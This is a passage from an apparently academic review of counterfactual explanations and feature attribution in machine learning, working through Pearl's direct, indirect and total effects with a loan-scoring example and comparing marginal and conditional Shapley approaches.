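Dandl and colleagues favour returning a set of explanations because several may be equally good, and a set is more likely to include one that suits the user's unstated preferences, though someone must still decide which to show. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a penalty to changing each feature, so that the search considers the most useful changes first. For example, a man warned about his risk of a heart attack gains little from learning that a woman would not have received the warning, so the user can rule out that explanation by assigning an infinite penalty to changing sex.

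### Sharing the credit among several changes

When an explanation changes two features, it does not show how much each contributed. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) give the example of a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 whose credit card application was refused. The application would have been approved if the person had been 28 with a salary of $4,000. Together, the two changes raise the score from 0.2 to 0.95, past the threshold of 0.5.

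Two proposed methods divide the increase in score among the changes. The greedy method makes the change that raises the score most, records the gain, and repeats this with the remaining changes. CounterShapley calculates a Shapley value for each change. In the credit card example, it assigns 53.3% of the increase to salary and 46.7% to age. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these shares come from comparing the case with its own altered version, and they add up to the difference between the two scores.

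Neither method gives the direct effect of each change. In the simulation example above, the two changes together raise the output by 3, from −1 to 2:

| Method | Raising X2 from 0.2 to 0.4 | Raising X3 from −0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −1 | +2 |
| Greedy | +1 | +2 |
| CounterShapley | 0 | +3 |

The greedy method measures the effect of changing X2 after X3 has already changed, which is an increase of 1. CounterShapley averages this with the −1 that X2 contributes when it changes first, and so gives X2 a score of zero, even though the output can't reach 2 unless X2 changes. The direct effects add up to 1 rather than the total change of 3, because each is measured with the other feature at its original value.

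*Refining Counterfactual Explanations with Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley towards Actionable Minimality* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) shortens explanations using Shapley values, which assign each feature a share of the credit. The method takes altered cases from any existing method, calculates each feature's Shapley value relative to those cases, and keeps a limited number of changes, favouring those with larger values. In the paper's experiments, the shortened versions achieved similar results with far fewer changes. Shapley values that ignored the altered cases led to unproductive choices.

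### What current software optimises

Researchers have proposed more than 300 ways of generating counterfactual explanations, according to Meulemeester and colleagues. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compare 14 of them on 18 datasets. They describe early methods as aiming mainly for the desired prediction and a small change, and they now measure four properties:

- Validity is how often the altered case gets the desired prediction.
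- Proximity is the distance between the original and altered cases.
- Sparsity is the fraction of features that change.
- Plausibility is how likely the altered case is, according to a statistical model of the training data.

These aims can conflict. Dandl and colleagues point out that an altered case very close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, which may not be the desired one. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets and finds that making the altered cases more plausible often makes them less varied, especially when features are strongly related.

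Methods handle the conflicts differently. One method in Dandl and colleagues' package finds the most similar real case with the desired prediction and copies its values into the original case, one feature at a time, until the prediction changes enough. Another keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all the criteria and lets the user choose among them.

People's opinions of explanations seem to have little to do with these measures. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as how understandable and plausible they were. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including closeness and the number of changes. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and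 combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could have missed moderate correlations, but probably not strong ones.

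## Direct, indirect and total effects when features influence one another

The direct effect of +8 and the required income of 62.5 are both calculated with the applicant's savings fixed at 25. If a higher income would also have raised the savings, the lender's model would have received new values for both and returned a different score. Causal researchers therefore split the total effect of a change into a direct part and an indirect part. The indirect part passes through a mediator, in this case savings, which the changed variable influences and which in turn influences the result.

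### Four effects of one change

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, defined these parts in a way that works for any structural causal model, linear or not. One of his examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The drug then has four different effects on a patient's recovery:

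- The total effect is the change when the patient takes the drug, along with however much aspirin the drug leads them to take.
- The controlled direct effect is the change when the patient takes the drug and the analyst fixes the aspirin at a chosen dose, the same with and without the drug.
- The natural direct effect is the change when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
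- The indirect effect is the change when the patient does not take the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

Each effect is useful for a different decision. The total effect measures how much good the drug does under people's present habits. Doctors deciding whether patients should avoid aspirin during treatment would compare the controlled direct effects at different aspirin doses. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, some more than others.

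The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which for this patient works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If the analyst fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is positive.

The indirect effect has no controlled version. Fixing the aspirin blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct path open, but the analyst cannot block the direct path the same way because it contains no variable to fix.

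In symbols, let a be the old value of the changed variable and b the new one. For one individual, M(a) is the value that the mediator takes when the changed variable is a, and Y(a, m) is the outcome when the changed variable is a and the mediator is m. The individual's background factors stay the same throughout. Then:

- total effect = Y(b, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a))
- controlled direct effect at m = Y(b, m) − Y(a, m)
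- natural direct effect = Y(b, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a))
- indirect effect = Y(a, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a))

### One fully observed case

The natural direct effect is hard to measure in a medical trial. Researchers would have to give each treated patient the dose of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the treatment, and they can't observe that dose in someone they have treated. Pearl credits the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland with pointing out that measuring the effect would require testing the same people twice.

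A model's score does not have this problem. The applicant's form already contains the savings that go with their actual income, so M(40) = 25, and anyone can run f as often as they like. The natural direct effect of raising income to 60 is

f(60, M(40)) − f(40, M(40)) = f(60, 25) − f(40, 25) = +8

If an analyst fixes savings at the observed value of 25, the controlled direct effect is also f(60, 25) − f(40, 25). So the two direct effects are equal for a fully observed case when the other features are held at their observed values.

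The natural direct effect and the effect of changing only income on the form are sure to match only when the comparison starts from the applicant's actual income. If the comparison is instead between incomes of 50 and 60, the natural direct effect holds savings at the level the applicant would have with an income of 50. Under the savings equation from earlier, S = 0.5 I + U with U = 5, that level is 30, not the 25 on the form. Both savings values give an effect of +4 in the lender's formula, but the effects would differ in a model that gave more points for income to people with larger savings.

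### The applicant on a higher income

Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction give the total effect. The applicant's background term stays at U = 5, so an income of 60 gives savings of 0.5 × 60 + 5 = 35, and the model's score becomes 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 35 = 45. The total effect is +14, and the lender approves the loan.

Running the model on all four combinations of old and new values separates the parts:

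| Income | Savings | Score | Change in score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 31 | | (actual form) |
| 60 | 25 | 39 | +8 | direct |
| 40 | 35 | 37 | +6 | indirect |
| 60 | 35 | 45 | +14 | total |

The indirect effect is the number of points gained when the form keeps the applicant's present income but lists the savings they would have had on a higher one. This combination is odd, but it isolates the effect of the extra savings.

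Each extra thousand of income adds 0.4 points directly and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points through savings, for a total of 0.7. The applicant is nine points short, so they need an income of 40 + 9 / 0.7, or about 52.9. At that income, their savings would be about 31.4.

The lender can now make two statements, and both are true if the savings equation is right. The first, "An income of 62.5 would have been enough", means that the model returns 40 for a form with an income of 62.5 and savings of 25. Running the model once confirms this, whatever determines people's savings.

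"An income of 52.9 would have been enough" means that with that income the applicant would have saved 31.4, and that the model gives the resulting form a score of 40. The lender can check the score by running the model, but the amount saved depends on the savings equation. Changing only the income on the form would give a score of about 36.1, which is still a refusal. This would not refute the statement, which assumes that savings change with income.

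### Why the parts may not add up

The applicant's direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the lender's formula has no interactions. Suppose the lender also awards 5 bonus points to anyone with an income of at least 55 and savings of at least 30. Changing only income still gives 39, and changing only savings still gives 37, because neither change alone qualifies for the bonus. Changing both gives 50. The total effect is now +19, which is 5 more than the sum of the direct effect (+8) and the indirect effect (+6), because the bonus requires both changes.

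Pearl proved a relation that holds with or without interactions:

total effect of going from a to b = indirect effect of going from a to b − direct effect of going from b to a

We can check this with the bonus example by lowering income from 60 to 40 while holding savings at 35. The score falls from 50 to 37, a direct effect of −13. Subtracting this from the indirect effect of 6 gives the total effect, 6 − (−13) = 19. In a linear model, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

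When features interact, the direct share of an effect has no single value. For the applicant with the bonus, it is 8/19, or 42%, when income rises from 40 to 60, and 13/19, or 68%, when income falls from 60 to 40. The patient who needs both the drug and aspirin is an extreme case. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers when treated.

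### Plotting total and direct effects

In *Causal Dependence Plots* (2024), Loftus, Bynum and Hansen extended ICE curves to cover indirect and total effects. Their method needs an auxiliary causal model, which they call an explanatory causal model, with equations for how the features influence one another. This model also includes the prediction as a variable, with f as its equation. It usually does not need an equation for the real outcome, such as repayment, because the plots show predictions.

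For each observation and each new value of the chosen feature, the method computes what the other features would have been, enters all the values into f and records the prediction. Joining the predictions gives a curve of total effects. For direct effects, the method enters the new value of the chosen feature but keeps the other features at their observed values. For indirect effects, it enters the computed values of the other features but keeps the chosen feature at its observed value.

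For the applicant, the total curve rises by 0.7 points per thousand of income and reaches 40 at an income of 52.9 thousand. The direct curve rises by 0.4 points per thousand and reaches 40 at 62.5 thousand.

Loftus and colleagues proved that the curves of individual natural direct effects are identical to ICE curves. Setting a feature to a new value in the causal model may change its descendants, the features that it influences directly or through others. Computing the direct effect then requires resetting every descendant to its observed value. This leaves the original observation with one entry altered, which is the input for an ICE curve. The causal equations no longer affect this input, so the result holds whatever they are, and one can draw the curve without knowing them. Since a partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves, it shows the average natural direct effect on the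 prediction.

A feature's total effect on a prediction can be opposite in direction to its direct effect. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules, and took the causal links among these molecules from published biology. When they raised the level of an enzyme called PKA and held the other inputs fixed, the prediction tended to fall, but it tended to rise when they let the molecules downstream of PKA respond.

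Another approach builds the links between features into the predictive model. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, point out that an ordinary neural network has no connections among its inputs, so the network alone can be used to compute only direct effects. They add such connections, following a causal diagram that the user must supply, and train them together with the rest of the network. They also penalize differences between the feature values that these connections produce and the recorded ones. The method assumes that no unobserved variable influences several of the others.

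### Predictions and real outcomes

The theorem about ICE curves concerns the model's output. Loftus and colleagues call this its most important limitation, and they illustrate it with a simulation of parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

P is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.5

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

In this example, richer parents bring more funding to a school, and more funding raises salaries. With funding fixed, however, higher parental income lowers salaries. Raising parental income P from 0.5 to 1 changes salary S by −(1 − 0.25) = −0.75 directly and by 2 × (1 − 0.125) = +1.75 through funding, so the total effect is +1.

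They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict salary from parental income and funding. With funding held fixed, the forest's predicted salary rose with parental income, although the true direct effect is negative. The ICE curves correctly showed how the forest responds, so the error was in the relationship the forest had learned.

A likely reason is that funding closely follows parental income in the data. A tree can use either one in place of the other and still predict well, and there are few cases of high parental income with low funding that would expose the mistake. When Loftus and colleagues plotted the forest's errors against either feature, they found no trend, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. They did find a trend in the errors when they simulated interventions on parental income.

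A direct effect on a prediction is not a direct effect on the real outcome. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes an algorithm that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their death rate. Adding asthma to a patient's file would lower the predicted risk, even though asthma does not protect anybody from pneumonia.

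Zhao and Hastie also describe when such plots do support a conclusion about the world. They noticed that the formula for the partial dependence plot is the same as one that Pearl had published for estimating causal effects from observational data. A causal reading requires a model that predicts well, a suitable plot and enough knowledge of the subject to draw a causal diagram. The diagram must satisfy two conditions, which together make up the back-door criterion:

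- None of the features held fixed is a descendant of the feature that changes.
- The features held fixed block every back-door path, meaning every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the changed feature. Such a path usually reflects a common cause of the feature and the outcome.

In the salary simulation, parental income fails the first condition because funding is one of its descendants. Funding passes both conditions, because parental income is not a descendant of funding and holding it fixed blocks the only back-door path. So of the two plots from the same model, only the one for funding could estimate a causal effect. Even then, the random forest would have to be accurate for the unusual combinations of values that the plot uses, which is difficult.

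If income affects savings, the lender's formula also fails the first condition. The 0.4 points per thousand then can't be an estimate of how much a higher income would improve the applicant's chances of repaying, even if the lender had designed the score to track repayment perfectly.

In their example, Zhao and Hastie examined air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution did not cause any of the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, which seems reasonable. They also had to assume that these features blocked every back-door path, which is harder to defend. In three kinds of model, the predicted price hardly changed with pollution until pollution reached a fairly high level, and then it dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to an unmeasured common cause.

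### Changing the reasons for a higher income

Pearl's calculation sets the applicant's income to 60 and changes only what follows from that. In practice, whatever raises an applicant's income may also affect their savings in other ways. Suppose the applicant would have earned 60 by taking a job in an expensive city, where higher rent lowers U from 5 to −3. Savings would be 0.5 × 60 − 3 = 27, and the score would be 40.2. If they would have earned 60 because they had never had a long illness, U might instead be 10. Savings would then be 40 and the score 48.

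A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and accounts for a different income by changing the background factors. An intervention instead keeps the background factors and overrides the equation for income. Some critics call such overrides "small miracles" because they amount to suspending a law of nature.

In October 2026, Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, defined the three effects in backtracking terms. His example is an office worker who starts working from home because of a change in circumstances, such as new caring responsibilities. The arrangement affects productivity directly and also through the time spent collaborating with colleagues. The calculation begins with people who work in the office and draws alternative circumstances for each of them from a probability distribution that the analyst chooses. It keeps only some of the draws and averages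 the change in productivity over those:

- For the total effect, it keeps draws in which the person works from home.
- For the direct effect, it keeps draws in which the person works from home and collaborates as much as before.
- For the indirect effect, it keeps draws in which the person stays in the office but collaborates as much as they would have from home.

Peña's effects also include any change in productivity that the new circumstances cause on their own. In his numerical example, productivity is the sum of three terms: 1 for working from home, 1 for a high level of collaboration, and a background term that averages 0.5. The natural direct effect of working from home is 1. Under one distribution of new circumstances, the background term averages 0.15, so the backtracking direct effect is 1 + 0.15 − 0.5 = 0.65. Under another, the term averages 0.85 and the effect is 1.35.

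Peña regards this dependence on the chosen distribution as a strength, because each distribution can represent a policy, such as subsidising home offices or childcare. This is a sensible way to compare policies, but "direct effect of working from home" is a misleading name for the result. The 0.35 difference between 0.65 and 1 comes from the new circumstances and would exist even if the person had stayed in the office. Peña's formulas do separate the two components.

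He also proves that the backtracking and ordinary total effects agree if the alternative circumstances have the same overall distribution as the actual ones and each background factor varies independently of the others. For the direct and indirect effects, his proof also requires a mediator with two values and a background factor that works like a fair coin.

The two approaches disagree much less about a model's score. The lender's formula has no background term, so it returns 39 for an income of 60 and savings of 25 however the applicant came to have them. The direct effect is therefore +8 on either approach. An income of 40 with savings of 35 always scores 37, so the indirect effect is +6. Only the total effect depends on why income rose. It is +9.2 with the move to the city, +14 with unchanged background factors and +17 without the illness.

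### When the causal model is wrong or unknown

The figures of +14 and 52.9 both depend on the assumption that savings rise by half of any increase in income. Other values fit the applicant's form equally well, because abduction adjusts U to match:

| Change in savings per extra thousand of income | Total effect of an income of 60 | Income needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +16.4 | 51.0 |
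| 0.5 | +14 | 52.9 |
| 0.3 | +11.6 | 55.5 |
| 0 | +8 | 62.5 |
| −0.5 | +2 | 130 |

In the last row, people who earn more save less, perhaps because the better-paid jobs are in expensive places. An applicant in this case who raised their income to 62.5 would still be refused, with a score of 33.25. So 62.5 is not a safe upper limit on the income a person would need, even though the statement about the form remains true.

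The total effect also depends on the direction of causation. Savings may affect income, as when interest on savings counts as income, or a common cause may affect both, as when rich parents help with careers and deposits. In either case, intervening on income would leave savings at 25, and the total effect would be +8. The lender's records could look much the same in all these cases, with higher earners having larger savings. The direct effect is +8 in every case, which is one reason to hold the other features fixed.

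Loftus and colleagues tested what happens when an arrow points the wrong way. In their simulation, X influences two mediators, M1 and M2, and the outcome is

Y = M1² + M2² − 0.5 X² + noise

where M1 is 0.5 X³ plus noise and M2 is 0.25 X³ plus noise. They compared the correct causal model with one in which M1 influences X. The wrong model produced misleading plots even when the predictive model had the right formula for Y. To see how large the error can be, take a case in which X and all the noise terms are zero, and raise X to 2. M1 becomes 4 and M2 becomes 2, so the prediction rises by 16 + 4 − 2 = 18. With the arrow reversed, M1 stays at zero, and the prediction rises by only 4 − 2 = 2.

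When several causal models are plausible, one can compute the total effect under each and report the range, though it covers only the models considered. Loftus and colleagues did this for the salary example, comparing the original model with one in which parental income has no influence on funding. They did the same for a random forest that classifies breast tumours. An algorithm that infers causal diagrams from data could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape, so they tried both directions and no link. The total effect of cell shape on the prediction depended on the choice.

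In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) measured more systematically how much these errors matter. Their software tests whether a model still depends on a feature that the model's owner has tried to remove. In one example, a lender stops using applicants' precise location but still uses commuting distance, which it calculates from location. Changing location alone has no effect on the prediction, but a person who moves house gets a new commuting distance and perhaps a new score. The software computes total effects by abduction, action and prediction, using a causal diagram that the user provides and equations that it estimates from data.

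Mazhar and Galhotra tested the effect of errors in the diagram on two standard test networks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring. With the correct diagram, the software put about 94% of pairs of features in the right order of influence. After they randomly added, deleted or reversed a fifth of the links, it still ordered at least 89% of pairs correctly, but the average error in the size of the effects roughly doubled. In 80% to 93% of the models that should have passed, a false link from the removed feature to one that the model used made the software report an influence that did not exist.

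Deleting the link from the feature to its most influential descendant did not hide the remaining influence, because other paths still carried it. This is less reassuring for the applicant, whose income affects savings by only one path, so deleting that link removes the indirect effect of +6.

Errors in the equations produced a similar pattern. In a simulation with curved relationships, straight-line equations gave the correct ranking of models in 29 of 30 comparisons, but the errors in effect size were four to five times as large as with more flexible equations. When the software skipped abduction, leaving out each case's own background term, the errors in effect size more than doubled on both networks.

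A rough causal model may therefore be good enough to find out whether a feature has any influence, or which of two features has more. A figure such as 52.9 depends on the exact size of an effect, which is the first thing to become inaccurate when the model is rough. Some of the equations are easy to get right. The lender's own software, for example, contains the formula for calculating commuting distance from two addresses. No such formula exists for how much a particular person would have saved on a higher salary.

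## Whether the other features should be held fixed

The direct effect of +8 describes a form on which income is 60 and savings are still 25. If people who earn 60 usually save more than that, few applicants would submit such a form. The argument for holding savings fixed anyway has three steps:

1. What needs explaining is the function f, not the people whose details it reads.
2. Anyone who runs f can set each input to any value, whatever the other inputs are.
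3. Links between income and savings in the world therefore have no bearing on how f responds to income.

### True features and inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes this argument precise by giving each feature two variables. One is the true feature, such as what the applicant earns, and the other is the input, the number that enters the program. The two are normally equal because someone copies the first into the second. Changing the income input from 40 to 60 breaks that link, since the applicant still earns 40. The applicant's savings don't change either, so the savings input stays at 25. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output.

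Janzing and colleagues discuss Shapley values, which require some way of filling in the features that the calculation has not yet reached. The marginal approach draws those features from the whole background dataset, while the conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the features already filled in. The theory behind SHAP was based on the conditional approach, and the software used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal approach is correct and that the theory was wrong to use the conditional one.

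Their example has two features that are always equal, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. For a case where both are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. The marginal approach attributes all of this difference to x1. Under the conditional approach, filling in x2 = 1 leaves only cases where x1 is also 1, so each feature gets 1/4, even though the model never uses x2.

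They also compared the two approaches on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements, and the marginal approach had smaller errors. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what the marginal approach computes for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how much the two approaches' results can differ, but they can't settle which approach to use.

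Wachter and colleagues defend fixed features partly because causal models are hard to build, but also because they want people to be able to check their records for mistakes. If a clerk typed 40 where the applicant had written 60, correcting the entry changes income and nothing else, so the correction changes the model's output by exactly +8. This holds however strongly income affects savings. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a mistake that affects several entries, as when a lender mixes up two people's files. Wachter and colleagues also allow explanations that change several features together, such as income and career, to keep the altered case realistic.

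### Features defined by other features

Some inputs can't change on their own without contradicting others. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person who weighs 81 kg and is 1.80 m tall has a BMI of 25. If a model takes height, weight and BMI as inputs, one can change the BMI to 30, leave the other two alone, and still get a score. But no such person could exist, because a BMI of 30 at that height requires a weight of 97.2 kg. A model of national economies that takes GDP, population and GDP per head as inputs has the same problem.

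The score for the contradictory record is also arbitrary. Suppose a developer adds this term to the model:

3 × (BMI − weight / height²)

The term is zero for every correct record, so adding it changes no patient's score. But it raises the direct effect of one extra point of BMI by 3.

The usual solution is to treat the BMI calculation as part of the model. The inputs are then height and weight, the software recomputes BMI whenever either changes, and the direct effect of weight includes its effect through BMI. This works because the formula gives BMI exactly from height and weight.

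If the model takes BMI as an input but not height or weight, its response to a change in BMI is well defined, but it's unclear what that change would mean for a person. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)* (2022) points out that infinitely many combinations of height and weight give the same BMI, so an effect of BMI could be due to either or both. Karimi and colleagues give the related example of a credit score, which people can change through their salary or savings but can't set directly.

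### Two features that are always equal

Even when a combination of values is possible, it may never have occurred in the training data. Take Janzing and colleagues' two features again, and compare three models: x1, x2 and 2·x1 − x2. When the features are equal, all three return the same number. No test on data of this kind could tell them apart, but they respond very differently when x1 changes alone:

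| Model | Direct effect of raising x1 from 0 to 1 | Marginal credit for x1 when both features are 1 | Conditional credit for x1 when both features are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |

The direct effects are correct for all three models. If someone submits a form on which x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the models will return 1, 0 and 2. But the data did not support any one of these answers over the others. Which model a developer gets depends on details of the training method, such as its starting weights.

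The conditional approach gives the same credit in every row because it uses only inputs that occur in the data, and the models agree on those inputs. This avoids arbitrary differences between the models, but it also means the approach can't be used to tell which model the lender has. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders, even under the conditional approach, if the features are strongly correlated but not identical and have equal true effects.

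So the argument for fixing the other features is right about what f returns. But the dependence between features still matters to the explanation, because it determines whether the data had any influence on the answer.

### What models do away from their data

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied features that are closely related but not identical. They generated an outcome equal to x1 plus a little noise, so a second feature, x2, had no influence on it. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, so almost no cases combined a high value of one with a low value of the other. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times.

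Among the training cases, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1, as they should. Away from those cases, the predictions also depended on x2. A tree assigns every input to a group of training cases. For an input with a high x1 and a low x2, some trees use a group where both features are high and others use a group where both are low, so the average falls in between. Neural networks failed in a different way, with predictions that varied much more from one trained network to the next as the inputs moved away from the data.

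ICE curves, which plot direct effects, followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could depart from it widely elsewhere. The curves still described the trained models correctly, although the models had not learned their responses in the regions without data from examples.

In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch measured permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Shuffling means the model has to make predictions for many unusual combinations, such as pregnant men if the features include sex and pregnancy. The simulation had 2,000 cases and ten features, five of which had a true coefficient of 1. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above the other three in forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. In linear models, the order was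 correct. More training data removed the exaggeration when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

The problem therefore requires both correlated features and a model flexible enough to behave differently where there are no data. Most models that people want explained are that flexible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find the same extrapolation errors in all non-trivial importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling, and propose alternatives that reduce or eliminate them.

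*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and argues that a model's predictions for such inputs are in a sense undefined, because its training included nothing like them. That is too strong for a lender's model, because an applicant whose form has an unusual combination of values still gets a score and a decision, and is entitled to ask what produced them.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

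Hooker and Mentch suspected that counterfactual explanations had similar problems but did not test them. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues tested them in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019). They call an altered case justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's decision changing along the way. An unjustified case lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired decision but which contains no correctly classified training case.

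To look for such pockets around a case, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the other class, and use its distance as a search radius.
2. Draw many random inputs within that radius and keep those that the model puts in the other class.
3. Group the inputs that are close enough together to form a chain, and check whether each group connects to the training case.
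4. Extend the search outwards for groups that remain unconnected, in case they connect to a training case further away.

Between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and the model. The highest figure came from a random forest trained on data about criminal reoffending. On average, 26.6% of the nearby inputs to which that model gave the other classification were unjustified. For Boston house prices, 63% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby with a random forest, compared with 29% with a support vector machine, which has smoother boundaries.

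Laugel and colleagues then ran three methods for generating counterfactuals on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby alternatives were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the explanations were justified, and on the reoffending data every method reached at least 94%. The pockets are common, but on the real datasets these methods usually produced explanations outside them, even in the cases chosen for being risky.

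A justified counterfactual can still be absurd. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single straight boundary, never produces unjustified counterfactuals. But if such a model gave points for age, an unbroken path of approvals could connect an applicant aged 300 to real, approved applicants. The test detects isolated quirks of a model, but it doesn't check whether an applicant could exist.

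### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither the marginal nor the conditional approach is right in general. They prefer the marginal approach for a refused loan applicant who wants to understand the lender's model, and the conditional approach for a scientist studying nature.

They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the marginal ranking.

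This result was nearly guaranteed because they measured risk in log odds, which in logistic regression is a weighted sum of the features. Setting a feature to its average changes that sum by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value, with the sign reversed. They also changed each feature while holding the others fixed, which assumed the answer to the question in dispute. The experiment does show that conditional values poorly predict what the model will do when someone edits a form.

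To study the scientist's case, Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because a gene the model ignored could still get credit through its correlation with one the model used. The model f was only a means of finding the genes, so the premise that f is what needs explaining does not hold here.

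A different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for the conditional values took six hours.

Giving credit to features the model ignores is less desirable when the aim is to explain the model itself. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left BMI out of the model, but the conditional values still gave it importance, so it would be wrong to tell a patient that BMI affected their score. They suggest that crediting unused features could help reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, though they acknowledge that simply checking correlations would also work.

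The two approaches can also differ in how easy they are to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to Shapley values that treat every missing feature as independent, but this variant also makes the problem of impossible inputs worse. Sometimes only one approach is possible. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from a dataset and its predictions without access to the model, so it can describe only the data.

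### What each remedy gives up

A plausibility constraint limits the search to altered cases that resemble the training data. Limiting each feature to the range seen in training, as Wachter and colleagues did for a diabetes model, is easy but still allows impossible combinations of values. Ruling those out requires a second model to estimate which combinations are likely, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that someone must check that model too. The explanation may also have to change several features at once, so it no longer isolates the effect of one.

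Another option is to train the original model so that its counterfactuals are more plausible. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) reports that this reduced a measure of implausibility by around 10% on three real tabular datasets and made no significant difference on two others. This approach can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

An altered case that is likely in general may still be out of reach for a particular person. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) gives the example of advice to get a master's degree without getting any older. Many people of the same age have one, so the altered case looks normal, but this person would need years to earn it.

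Mahajan and colleagues tested a method that keeps altered cases close to the training data. For respecting such constraints, it scored zero on a small simulated dataset and about 40% on a wine grape dataset and an income dataset. They deliberately made the income data hard by selecting low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, so that the most typical high earner was younger than the person asking. The experiment shows that a plausible change isn't necessarily feasible, but 40% is not an estimate of how such methods usually perform.

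Conditional sampling avoids unusual combinations by letting the other features change with the chosen one, as they do in the data. Suppose the lender stopped using income and scored applicants at 0.6 × savings. If people who earn 60 have savings 10 higher on average than people who earn 40, raising income from 40 to 60 would add 6 points under conditional sampling, even though the model no longer uses income. Conditional sampling also ignores the direction of causation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) objects that it allows a feature to be credited with the influence of its own causes, so savings could be credited with points that come from income. The same paper criticises the marginal approach for leaving out indirect effects.

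Causal constraints address the direction of causation. Mahajan and colleagues replace the usual distance for any feature with known causes. For savings, it becomes

distance = |new savings − savings expected at the new income|

The search can then raise savings along with income without adding to the distance. But the expected value is an average, and some people differ from it. For example, an applicant with an income of 40 might have savings of 35, when the average at that income is 25. Leaving this applicant's savings unchanged counts as a distance of 10, while cutting them to 25 counts as zero. Pearl's procedure avoids this by keeping each person's own background term.

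*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) observes that the full causal model is often unknown in practice. Simple rules require less knowledge than full equations. Mahajan and colleagues also tried rules such as "age can't fall", and a version that learned from examples labelled feasible or infeasible. With 100 labels, nearly 80% of that version's counterfactuals obeyed the rule about age. Someone still has to supply the rules or the labels.

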